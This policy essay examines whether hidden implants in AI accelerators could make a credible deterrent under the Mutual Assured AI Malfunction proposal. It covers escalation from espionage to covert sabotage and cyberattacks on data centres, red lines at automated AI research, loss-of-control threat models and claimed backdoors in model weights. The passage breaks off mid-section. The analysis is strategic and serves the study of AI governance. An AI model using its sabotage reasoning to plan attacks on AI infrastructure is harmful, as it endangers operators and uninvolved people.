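# Hidden Chip Sabotage as a Deterrent Against Rival AI Projects

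## Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

Deterrence means persuading another party not to act by making the action look too harmful to them or too likely to fail. States have long used it against invasion and nuclear attack. Since 2025, some strategists have proposed using it against AI projects too, so that a state trying to build a dangerously powerful system would risk sabotage by its rivals. Such a project needs thousands of AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for training and running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) used in data centres. This makes the chips an obvious place to look for a weak point. An implant is a hidden, deliberate alteration to hardware that lets an outsider degrade or disable it. Engineers also call it a hardware trojan when it is in the chip itself. It is unclear whether implants put into a rival's chips before a crisis could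 support a threat of sabotage. No public evidence shows a state adopting them for that purpose, so the argument has to rest largely on theory and similar cases.

Theorists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces the other side that its action will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond that failure. A good vault deters burglars by denial, while a prison sentence deters them by punishment. A threat to wreck an AI project is mostly denial, since the threatened loss is the project itself. A threat to black out the owner's cities in return would be punishment. An implant in an accelerator could take away a project's computing power and do little else, so if it deters at all, it deters by denial.

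### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the best-known proposal of this kind, a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states respond to any rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike.

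Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, that state can use it for weapons research and might develop, for example, a missile defence good enough to negate its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If the state loses control, every state is in danger, including the builder. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes the dilemma in similar terms and concludes that rivals would threaten or carry out sabotage in either case. The argument is attractive because it gives a government reason to feel threatened whether or not it believes superintelligence can be controlled.

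The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a state keeps control of the system and uses it peacefully, or shares it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that no rival could rely on a promise to do so, and give the example that American assurances would not comfort Russia. Hendrycks does leave room for states to build superintelligence later on agreed terms, with clear sharing of the benefits, so the threat he has in mind is aimed only at a state that tries to build it unilaterally.

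The authors say such a bid could take the form of an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as "fully autonomous AI research and development", whereas today AI assists human researchers. In a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks describes making 100,000 copies of an AI that is very good at AI research and running them in parallel, each at perhaps 100 times human speed and without sleep. A laboratory that had some 200 researchers would then have a vastly larger workforce designing its own successors. A lead of a few months could become one that nobody can close. Human oversight would also be at its weakest, which is why the authors see this process as the main route to losing control.

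Hendrycks and Khoja therefore treat the recursion as a red line, a stated or understood threshold that brings a response when crossed. They do not think the line has to be exact. They note that American generals have threatened nuclear force against sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying what counts as sufficient, and that no rival seems eager to test the limit.

Hendrycks and Khoja then argue that sabotage is easy. Frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, they say, and the data centres are hard to bury because they are so large and give off so much heat. They add that security at most laboratories is lax and that a powerful state could choke the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Fixing all these weaknesses would take time and money that developers in a race want to spend elsewhere.

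*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) offers some evidence that sabotage is feasible, although its purpose is to protect an American project. Harris and Harris took former special forces operators through a working AI data centre, which they valued at about $2 billion. One operator judged that a strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's security lead guessed that recovery would take "six months at least" and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris withheld the method, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. They also report that simple, cheap additions would block the lowest-cost version of the attack. Their finding is good evidence that data centres were vulnerable in 2024 and 2025, but weaker evidence that they must remain so.

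MAIM's proponents infer that it is the default, arising without anyone designing it, because states have a strong motive for sabotage and an easy means of carrying it out. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the minimal forms need no new treaty, although more stable forms would include verification and enforcement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls a broader version a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, agrees only that it may be a default, and adds that stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese AI data centres, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might respond to an American project with similar threats.

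All this was a forecast at the time. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, and that China was not yet talking about the matter. By September 2026, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky had reported in *We're all going to die?* (2026) that China's state security minister had called American AI a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure. The theory depends on such high-level alarm about AI, but the minister's statement falls well short of a threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands require little persuading, because their job already includes spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. This may well be true, and it explains why a state would have the means of sabotage, but it leaves open whether the state would tell its rival about them.

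Hendrycks and his co-authors deny advocating attacks. Critics dispute most of the steps above, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sorts the objections by the claim each one challenges.

### The escalation ladder

MAIM borrows the idea of an escalation ladder from Cold War strategy. The ladder ranks responses from mild and covert to severe and open, and the version by Hendrycks and colleagues has five rungs. They call any attack that disables or degrades a rival's AI project a maiming attack.

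Espionage is the lowest step of escalation. Intelligence services find out what a rival is building and where, without damaging anything. Hendrycks thinks spying on American companies is nearly trivial, because a single zero-day (a software flaw unknown to its maker) in Slack, the workplace chat program, would let a spy see almost everything going on at several leading laboratories.

Covert sabotage comes next. Planted or blackmailed insiders tamper with training data, a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) or chip factories. Hackers may gradually degrade the training process, so that after months of work the model performs worse than expected. Training is unpredictable enough that the owner may blame bad luck.

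If covert sabotage is not enough, a state can move to overt cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or on the power plant that feeds it. The owner would then know that somebody had attacked. Hendrycks favours building data centres away from cities, because disabling a power plant that also serves a city would hurt many people uninvolved in the project and make war more likely.

The next step is physical attacks on the data centres themselves, which the paper treats as a last resort and Hendrycks calls "pretty needless" given what cyberattacks could do. The highest step is broader hostilities, where a state threatens things unrelated to AI or climbs the escalation ladders that already exist between great powers. At this level, the state is threatening punishment rather than denial.

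Below that top rung, MAIM differs considerably from its nuclear model. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that retaliatory strikes are not MAIM's core mechanism. Hendrycks and Khoja agree and present this as an advantage. Sabotage under MAIM is preemptive, so a rival acts when it judges a project to be an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. They also argue that the victim doesn't need to know who did it, because the prospect of losing the project discourages the builder whoever the saboteur is. That holds only if the builder expects sabotage, so a string of failures that looks like bad engineering delays a project without deterring anyone.

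Much of the proposal's claim to be safe depends on its lower rungs, such as covert sabotage and cyberattack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that better surveillance and tighter security could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which the paper regards as dangerously unstable. This is probably the best reason for a strategist to consider implants, because a project that cuts its network connections and vets its staff still has to run on chips that somebody else may have made.

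### What the proposal says about hardware

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not mention implants. It mentions hardware several times, and readers could easily read too much into those passages.

The paper's closest example to hidden chip sabotage is tampering at chip fabrication plants, which it lists as a form of covert sabotage. This could refer to spoiling batches or losing months of production at least as plausibly as to making chips that leave the factory working normally with a hidden fault inside, and the paper does not describe such chips. It also mentions cyberattacks that would make GPUs fail more often. More frequent failures would slow a large training run because thousands of chips have to work in step. But these attacks target ordinary chips after the owner has installed them, and nobody has to have altered the chips beforehand.

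The remaining passages concern possible controls that, unlike a hidden implant, everyone would know about: off-switches that rival states would hold jointly, and locks in a chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) that the maker would declare to buyers.

Later writing by supporters and sympathisers does little to make chip implants part of MAIM. When Hendrycks and Khoja call hardware supply chains fragile, they mean that a state could block deliveries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists chip supply chains among the extreme measures on its ladder, referring to their destruction. Anyone who argues for chip implants as an instrument of MAIM is therefore extending the proposal and has to justify the extension.

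The literature on protecting data centres discusses hidden hardware much more directly, as a danger. Harris and Harris warn that an American superintelligence project built from existing supply chains could embed Chinese "trojan horses" deep in its facilities. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* summarises their finding that many critical data-centre components come mostly or only from China. The dependence is nearly reversed for accelerators. Hendrycks puts more than 90 per cent of the value added in the AI chip supply chain in countries allied with the West, with Taiwan at the final stage. If each side had implants in the other's equipment, they would probably be in different components.

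Harris and Harris present such sabotage as a way to win the race to superintelligence, not as a deterrent. The national security professionals they interviewed worry that an American laboratory will get close to superintelligence, China will steal what it needs and then quietly and deniably sabotage the laboratory's further work, and Chinese companies will finish building the technology. The sabotage in this scenario succeeds completely and helps one side win, whereas MAIM is supposed to stop both sides from racing.

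### Sabotage that has to be in place first

Unlike an implant, most steps on the escalation ladder can be prepared after a state has chosen its target. With a cyberattack, for example, a state can learn that a particular project has become dangerous, then study that project's networks and suppliers and look for a way in.

An implant has to be pre-placed, that is, put into the target's equipment before any crisis, for possible later use. The accelerators in a data centre were made some time before the project that now runs on them, and engineers settled their design even earlier. Harris and Harris stress that nobody can rework chip designs overnight and that moving critical supply chains to safer countries takes years. They mean this as a warning to the defender, who cannot quickly replace suspect equipment, but a saboteur who wants to get something into a chip faces the same delays. The saboteur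 must act years ahead, when nobody can say which company or ministry will run the project that matters, or whether any will.

That leaves the saboteur with two unattractive choices. It can alter chips bound for one likely buyer and hope it guessed right, or it can alter a great many chips, most of which will do harmless work for customers of no strategic interest, and any of which might expose the sabotage. In both cases, a government has to approve sabotage of a rival's equipment before the rival has provoked it. This is hard to reconcile with a threat meant to be conditional on the rival crossing a red line, though the government could reply that placing an implant and using it are separate decisions.

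The case for placing sabotage in advance is stronger if a recursion would be fast. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between the start of fully automated research and superintelligence, which would leave rivals "plenty of time to disrupt". That is enough time for a cyberattack but far too little to slip an implant into a generation of chips. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks the interval could be days to weeks. On that view, even a cyberattack prepared from scratch might come too late, and only something already in place would be quick enough.

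Chip sabotage differs from cyberattack in degree. Cyber commands also prepare before a crisis, by trying to gain early access to foreign systems and keep it. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists "prepositioning" for a cyberattack among the harms that an insider at a critical facility could do. But a hacker who loses access can look for another way in, and can switch targets if the important project turns out to be elsewhere. The maker of an altered chip cannot control where its buyers send it or recall it for improvement.

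A pre-placed implant also depends on the owner not knowing about it, which conflicts with what MAIM requires. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the readiness to maim to be "common knowledge", meaning that each side has it, knows that the other has it, and knows that the other knows. Otherwise a government might misjudge how far its rivals would go and start the project that the threat was supposed to prevent. But a government that learns of implants in its accelerators can buy different chips, test the ones it has, or keep them away from sensitive work.

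Software vulnerabilities have the same problem as chip implants. The paper suggests the number of critical zero-days as one measure of MAIM, but a zero-day is of little use once the software's maker learns of it and fixes the flaw. However, a state with a large stock of zero-days can admit to having many without identifying any, and can keep finding more. It has only one chance to put implants in a given generation of chips, years before it might use them. In discussing how to protect AI models, the paper also suggests that companies could announce backdoors in their own model weights, whether or not the backdoors exist. This would presumably make a thief wary of using a stolen copy. Could a state similarly convince a rival that the rival's chips contain implants, without helping it find any?

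## What a sabotage threat must achieve to deter

A state that can wreck a rival's AI project may still fail to deter the rival, because deterrence depends on what the rival expects. The rival has to know which conduct would bring sabotage and conclude that the conduct isn't worth it.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) breaks this down into seven conditions. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit in Berkeley that wants governments to build the means to halt frontier AI development altogether, so it has no quarrel with the aim of stopping a race. Its complaint is that MAIM's threat would not work. The essay draws on *Understanding Deterrence* by Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND and himself one of MAIM's critics. For a threat to deter, MIRI says:

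1. The other side has no way of doing the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can detect a crossing.
3. It can explain the line clearly.
4. The other side believes it has the means to carry out the threat.
5. The other side believes it would go through with it, despite the cost to itself.
6. The threatened loss outweighs what the other side stands to gain.
7. The other side's leaders respond to gains and losses at all.

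MIRI illustrates its framework with the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. An invasion would require an attack that everyone would notice, so the first two conditions are easily met, even though Washington is deliberately vague about how it would respond. The same conditions are much harder to meet for AI. MIRI applies its conditions to MAIM as a whole and does not discuss chip implants, so any conclusion about implants is an inference from those conditions, not MIRI's own finding.

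### Drawing a red line and seeing a rival cross it

MIRI thinks the red lines are the weakest part of MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, which MIRI objects is almost the last point at which a rival could react. AI systems that write software for paying customers could start work on their own successors with little outward change, so a rival would have to watch very closely and respond very fast. Drawing the line earlier, at models that are merely capable of automated research, has other problems. A company that trains a model to program well will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not it wants to. Its developers can't predict how good the model will be, and they can make it more capable after training by giving it better tools. A foreign government relying on spies would know even less.

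A rival can also approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI calls this "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They point out that nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem, because a nuclear strike is unmistakable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that there is a line at all. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields long before others, in which case an attack would never become clearly justified.

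Making the threat more precise would not fully solve this problem. Karl Mueller, also of RAND, notes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that an explicit red line shows an opponent how close it can safely go. A vaguer threat might keep the opponent further away.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply rests on the same idea. They accept that a threshold such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks) would be too vague to guide anybody. But they compare a moderately vague red line to the word "reasonable" in law, which constrains people although no statute defines it exactly. Governments can make the line more precise later by talking to each other. Oscar Delaney's analysis for IAPS, a think tank, gives a military example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian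 jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if it were sure of going unpunished.

This is a good answer to the demand for an exact line, but it helps implants less, because in the NATO example only the line is vague. Russia knows that NATO has missiles and fighter aircraft. A rival with hidden implants in its chips would be unsure of the line and unaware of the means of enforcing it. Still, a state could announce a red line without mentioning chips. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting American AI, similarly recommends that a government deter attacks on AI assets by signaling its red lines clearly while keeping its response options and intelligence sources secret. So a state relying on an implant could still meet the third condition.

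The second condition is harder to meet because a rival's progress is difficult to observe. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that chips, computing power and data centres, which are the easiest things for a foreign government to count, are poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had needed far less computing power than comparable American ones. Better algorithms had made up much of the difference, and those are much harder to see from outside. Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and that at least a dozen American laboratories are working on frontier models, many at several sites. More spying may not help, because access that reveals a rival's progress can also be used to steal its work, and the rival may respond as if that were the aim.

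Arnold describes two ways to get this wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, mistakenly conclude that it was trying to build superintelligence, and sabotage a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and not act until it was too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is probably true, but it doesn't make a threat of sabotage any easier to target. They also expect the threat to give states leverage to demand inspections, which would show them more of each other's projects. MIRI had already argued that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat and needs a working threat to get the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is to begin with espionage and add verification as it becomes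 available, which works only if states can at first learn enough from espionage alone to know when to act.

An implant that can only degrade or disable a chip gives the saboteur no information about what the chip is computing. However, it could help the saboteur reach targets that other attacks would miss. Wildeford and Delaney worry that developers could evade attacks by putting data centres underground or spreading training over many sites, but implants would go wherever the chips went. The saboteur would still have to decide which chips to disable, and would have more to lose from a mistake than a hacker would, because investigating one failed data centre might expose the implants in all the others.

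MIRI's preferred remedy is to move the red line much earlier, to advanced chip manufacturing or to concentrating large amounts of computing power in one place. Outsiders can observe both more easily than they can observe research, and nobody can currently build a frontier system without them. An implant would suit such a line fairly well because it acts directly on the computing power that the line restricts. However, the state would be threatening data centres that might only be answering customers' questions.

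### Making the threat believable

The objection to MAIM that matters most for the fourth condition is that sabotage delays a project without denying it success. MIRI notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to a version saved before the damage. Malware that destroys equipment has trouble reaching enough of it. MIRI says that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have. AI hardware varies and has many owners, who could stop such an attack from spreading by turning off the power.

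The essay also reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players often had the United States and China secretly sabotage each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. MIRI admits that the sample is limited. Mazarr reaches a similar conclusion about open attacks, arguing that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

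Hendrycks and Khoja argue for the opposite view on the grounds that AI projects are exposed now and would be expensive to protect. Even if both points are true, they don't show that a damaged project could not resume. The exposure also may not last. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks during the transition to AGI. If that works, a rival's sabotage will achieve less and the threat of it will deter less.

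Implants have two advantages, leaving aside whether they could reach enough chips and how quickly the owner would recover. An implant does not have to spread from machine to machine, so the owner could not contain it by cutting power to the other machines. It also does not depend on lax security at the laboratory. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that mutual sabotage requires security strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere, and implants would make that balance easier to strike.

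But the fourth condition concerns what the rival believes, so a perfectly hidden implant fails it, however well it works. A state could disclose the implant, but would risk losing it. Or it could make a general threat to stop any recursion and rely on the implant to carry it out. That threat would be sincere, but until the rival learned of the implant, it would believe the threat only for other reasons, such as the state's record of cyberattacks.

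Wildeford and Delaney question whether a state would be willing to sabotage a rival's AI project, since the rival could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen that fear by committing to massive retaliation against anyone who sabotages its AI projects. In a comment on the article, a defender of MAIM calls this "effective hardening" and concedes that it's plausible, though destabilising.

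Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American threat to answer destructive cyberattacks with nuclear force as an example of a useful vague red line. The example helps the critics, because a threat that protects the power grid might equally protect American data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja's more direct answer is that norms will change as governments come to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change in this way among onlookers, but the country whose data centres have just failed is the least likely to accept the argument, and that country decides whether to retaliate.

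A state's willingness to carry out sabotage is more believable if it can act in secret, because, as Mueller notes, threats of retaliation have little effect on an attacker who expects to stay hidden. He adds that attacks small or subtle enough to conceal may also have limited effects, which makes them less attractive. A state might hope to avoid this trade-off with implants that do great damage without revealing who was responsible. How realistic that hope is depends on whether the victim could identify the saboteur.

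### Making the attempt not worth the risk

A sabotage threat may fail to deter a rival even if the rival believes it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state loses essentially as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, because it loses the programme either way. The state might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

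A little arithmetic shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a government values success at *V*, would lose *c* by trying and failing, and thinks there is a probability *p* that sabotage will defeat its project. Its expected gain from trying is

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pc*.

If halting gains it nothing, the government should halt only when this is negative, which means when

*p* > *V* / (*V* + *c*).

If the government would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from failure, it will hold back only if it thinks sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely to work. If it would gain ninety-nine times as much, the figure is 99 per cent. Rehman and his co-authors in effect treat *c* as close to zero, since failing would leave the government hardly worse off than halting, and then only near-certain sabotage deters. Mueller argues more generally, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, that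 deterrence by denial depends on the attempt itself involving a substantial loss, because someone who would lose little by trying has little reason not to try, even when success is unlikely.

The stakes make deterrence harder still. MIRI stresses that the paper proposing MAIM describes the prize as lasting global dominance and the penalty for losing as subjugation or destruction. A government that believes this will value success enormously, and even more if it thinks that stopping would let someone else win. Delay is also a weaker threat than defeat, since a project that loses six months to sabotage can still come first if its nearest competitor is a year behind. MIRI concludes that MAIM would need to threaten things beyond the AI project, which would turn it into deterrence by punishment and make it considerably more dangerous.

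The position may be less hopeless than this suggests, for two reasons. First, MIRI itself concedes that leaders are often averse to risk and may refuse a gamble that looks favourable on paper, especially if they could lose a huge investment or start a wider conflict. Second, *c* isn't zero, because a frontier project costs billions of dollars and its owner wouldn't want to waste them.

How much of that money is at risk depends on the kind of sabotage. If a company moves accelerators it bought to serve ordinary customers over to automated research, and somebody corrupts the work, it loses some months but can go back to serving customers. If an implant permanently disabled the accelerators, the company would lose that business too. Chip sabotage could therefore deter more strongly than tampering with a training run, because it would raise the cost of failure somewhat above the loss of the project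 alone. But *c* and *p* in the calculation are what the government believes them to be, so an implant its leaders don't know about won't affect either one.

The same difficulty affects the seventh condition, that leaders respond to costs and benefits. MIRI worries that private companies do most of the work, and that a government may let them continue because it fears that intervening would lose it the chance of winning. With hidden implants, those companies' engineers would be the first to see anything go wrong, and they would probably report a hardware fault. If the government hears only about a maintenance problem, it can't take the sabotage into account when deciding whether to intervene.

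Hendrycks and Khoja also reply to Rehman and his co-authors that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps racing. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its project that it could otherwise have spent on research. If other states tied their threats to especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, the rival might choose safer ones. And a rival that kept hardening its data centres despite repeated warnings would reveal its intentions, so other states could justify stronger measures.

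These claims are reasonable for an open threat, but hidden implants would provide almost none of the benefits. A company that suspects nothing spends nothing on checking its chips and has no reason to prefer a safer method of research. Suspicion could have some of these effects whether or not it was justified. Delaney suggests that China might insert trojans into American training runs "or claim that they have done so", leaving the United States unable to trust its own models for military work. That example concerns models and software, but doubts about chips, which a state can spread without altering any, could have a similar effect.

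### Whether the victim has to know who did it

Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence worked partly because attribution was clear. The victim of a cyberattack, unlike a country under nuclear attack, may not know whom to strike back at. Hendrycks and Khoja think attribution is irrelevant to a scheme based on preemption.

Their argument is stronger on this point, and it makes anonymous implants look more suitable than the critics' comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. A government that expects somebody to disable its chips as soon as it begins a recursion can be deterred without knowing who would do it. Anonymity also helps with the fifth condition, since a saboteur who fears no retaliation is more likely to carry out the threat.

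A state that threatens sabotage will find it hard to stay anonymous. If it has warned its rival not to start a recursion and the rival's accelerators then fail, it becomes the obvious suspect. Several states might issue the same warning, which would spread the suspicion, but few of them could have altered advanced accelerators, because few countries help make them. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that American deterrence stay credible when attribution is contested, and a government that took this advice might act on strong suspicion without waiting for proof.

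Anonymity also makes it hard to reassure the rival, because an unknown saboteur can't promise to leave its implants unused. A threat gives the other side a reason to comply only if compliance keeps it safe, so a government that suspects implants in its chips will want to know that they won't be used if it complies. MIRI's essay doesn't list this reassurance among its seven conditions, but it recommends research on combining threats with credible assurances. Reassurance matters more for implants than for most weapons, because the altered chips would stay in the rival's data centres after it had backed down, and even a known saboteur would have trouble proving that it would leave them alone.

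### Deterring a project or only slowing it

Sabotage that works slows a project whatever its owner believes, but it deters the owner only if they expect both that a forbidden project will fail and that a permitted one will be left alone. Hidden implants could greatly raise the actual chance of failure without changing either expectation.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early acts of sabotage can themselves serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. This is plausible for an overt cyberattack on a power plant, but an owner whose chips are failing first has to realise that somebody is responsible. In an invented example, ordinary faults ruin one large training run in five, a saboteur would ruin nine in ten, and the owner initially puts the chance of a saboteur at 5 per cent. The owner should raise that estimate to about 19 per cent after one failed run and about 83 per cent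 after three in a row, provided that ordinary faults strike each run independently.

By then the owner has good reason to look for a culprit, but still doesn't know what the culprit wants. The failures would look much the same whether a foreign government objected to automated research, objected to any large training run, or wanted its own companies to get ahead. The owner would naturally replace the suspect equipment and try again. In principle, the owner could work out the rule by noticing that chips fail only during automated research, but that would take several attempts, and the owner may make only one serious attempt at a recursion.

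Slowing a project may still be very valuable. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that any deterrence based on sabotage will be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will eventually let developers get around it. But it counts the extra time as a benefit, since researchers could use it to work on unsolved safety problems. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise hope to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. Covert sabotage could provide some of that time.

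Forecasts of whether MAIM will "work" often combine the effects of threats and actual attacks. In the IAPS analysis, Delaney gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that this kind of conflict will set AI development back by at least six months. The figure is the product of three guesses: a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that it will then resort to sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down in response. Delaney's definition of success covers both threats and attacks, so a six-month delay from unexplained hardware trouble would count even if the sabotage deterred nobody.

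A state that only wants to delay a rival's AI project does best if the rival keeps blaming the chip failures on bad luck. But a state that wants its rival to show restraint has to explain at some point what the failures are for, and the rival's engineers will then know to look for a cause.

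## The trade-off between keeping a capability secret and threatening with it

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will automatically respond to any American nuclear attack by wiping out all life on earth. The Soviet ambassador reveals that the machine exists only after a rogue American general has ordered an attack. Dr. Strangelove, who advises the American president, complains that the whole point of such a machine "is lost … if you keep it a secret".

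*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses this scene to introduce a harder problem than the one in the film. The Soviets could have announced their machine safely, because knowing about it would not have helped anyone to stop it. But real states often have clandestine capabilities, which are military or intelligence capabilities that may stop working if the adversary learns of them. A new tank loses the benefit of surprise once the enemy has heard of it, but it still works. A way of disabling the enemy's missiles through a software flaw may not, because the enemy can fix the flaw. Austin Long said on the podcast of the journal *International Security* (2021) that the military value of such a capability may drop to zero.

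An implant in a rival's accelerators fits this definition well because it depends on a weakness in equipment that the rival owns and can inspect. Green and Long's theory is about military secrets in general, so applying it to chips is an inference, although Long names threats to physical supply chains as a growing source of clandestine capabilities.

### Silence, a bare claim or a demonstration

A state with a clandestine capability can keep quiet about it, say that it has it, or prove that it has it. Green and Long find problems with all three options.

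Secrecy keeps the implants working but deters nobody, and it may even encourage the rival. In *Selective Disclosure*, a study of when states should reveal new weapons, Mahnken (2020) warns that an opponent who leaves secret American weapons out of its estimates may become overconfident and more willing to fight. Similarly, a government that thinks its data centres are safe might start a recursion it would otherwise have put off, and learn of the implants only when its chips fail.

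Secrecy also causes trouble for the state that keeps the secret. Green and Long describe how the United States restricts its most sensitive programmes to a few people, so that many players in even its classified war games hear only that some capability exists and will work. One wargamer called this "magic pixie dust". The officials who decide where to draw a red line on AI research could be as poorly informed about an implant. In *Article Review 145* (2020), a review of Green and Long's work, James Holmes of the Naval War College worries that a weapon its users have never practised with in realistic conditions could turn out to be useless. A state could hardly rehearse on the accelerators in a rival's data centre without risking discovery.

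A bare claim is a statement that one has a capability, without proof. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the American General Turgidson dismisses the Doomsday Machine as "an obvious commie trick", and Green and Long expect real bare claims to meet similar disbelief. The disbelief is reasonable, because a claim is evidence of implants only if a state that has them is more likely to make it than a state that doesn't. If a bluffer would say the same thing, the rival should not change its estimate of whether the implants exist.

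Announcing hidden implants could even make a rival less likely to believe they exist, because a state with real implants risks losing them by revealing them, a risk that a bluffer doesn't face. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its chips contain a foreign state's implants. It also thinks that the foreign state would announce the implants a quarter of the time if it had them, and would bluff half the time if it didn't. When it hears an announcement, the government should lower its estimate to about 11 per cent.

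A claim of hidden sabotage would cost a chip-exporting state money, because foreign customers would stop buying from its companies. Accepting that loss would show that the state cared a great deal about the rival's project. But a bluffing state would lose the same customers as an honest one, so the loss does little to show whether the claim is true.

A claim can cost a rival money even if the rival mostly disbelieves it. Mahnken recommends that the United States sometimes hint at capabilities that may not exist, to shake an opponent's confidence and complicate its planning. Suppose a company owns $2 billion of accelerators and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will use implants to destroy them. A search with a 50 per cent chance of finding and removing any implants would be worth up to $50 million to the company, even though it thinks an attack is unlikely. Suspicion can also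 bring scrutiny without any threat from a foreign government. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier 2025) notes that China's cyber regulator called a meeting with Nvidia about alleged remote shutdown functions.

Such a bluff makes the rival spend time and money, but gives it little reason to stop its AI project. Talking openly about implants is also a poor tactic for a state that has them, because it provokes the search most likely to find them. The rival can work this out, so it has another reason to suspect that a state talking openly about implants has none.

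The remaining option is to demonstrate the capability. If a state disabled some of a rival's accelerators and claimed responsibility, few would doubt that it had the capability. But the rival would then know to look for sabotage and would have the failed chips to examine. Green and Long warn more generally that a demonstration can help the opponent develop countermeasures, after which the capability is useless for both fighting and deterrence.

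Martin Libicki's RAND report for the Pentagon, *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (2013), examines how states can demonstrate their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The most obvious way to prove that one can hack into a system, Libicki says, is to do it and "leave a calling card" (quoted in Harris, 2013). He argues that brandishing should show that the capability exists, that the state might use it in particular circumstances, and that it would really hurt. Hackers find the last hard to prove because getting into a system is different from making it fail. A summary of the report in the magazine *Al Jundi* adds that an intrusion may still frighten a target that cannot tell the two apart, and that repeated intrusions make a stronger impression.

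When an implant disables a chip, the harm is obvious, and anyone who owns the same model will conclude that theirs could fail too. But the state that planted it cannot easily repeat the demonstration, because once its implants are discovered, it may have to wait for the next generation of chips to plant more. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists whether states could sabotage AI projects repeatedly as an open research question, and implants seem to be among the harder methods to repeat.

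### How much deterrence survives a search

An announcement can deter only if the rival expects some of the implants to survive the search that follows. By the earlier calculation, a government should hold back only when its estimate of the chance of sabotage, *p*, exceeds *V* / (*V* + *c*), where *V* is its gain from success and *c* its loss from failure. This threshold is 0.5 if *V* and *c* are equal, and 0.8 if *V* is 100 and *c* is 25. These values are illustrative, and only the ratio of *V* to *c* matters.

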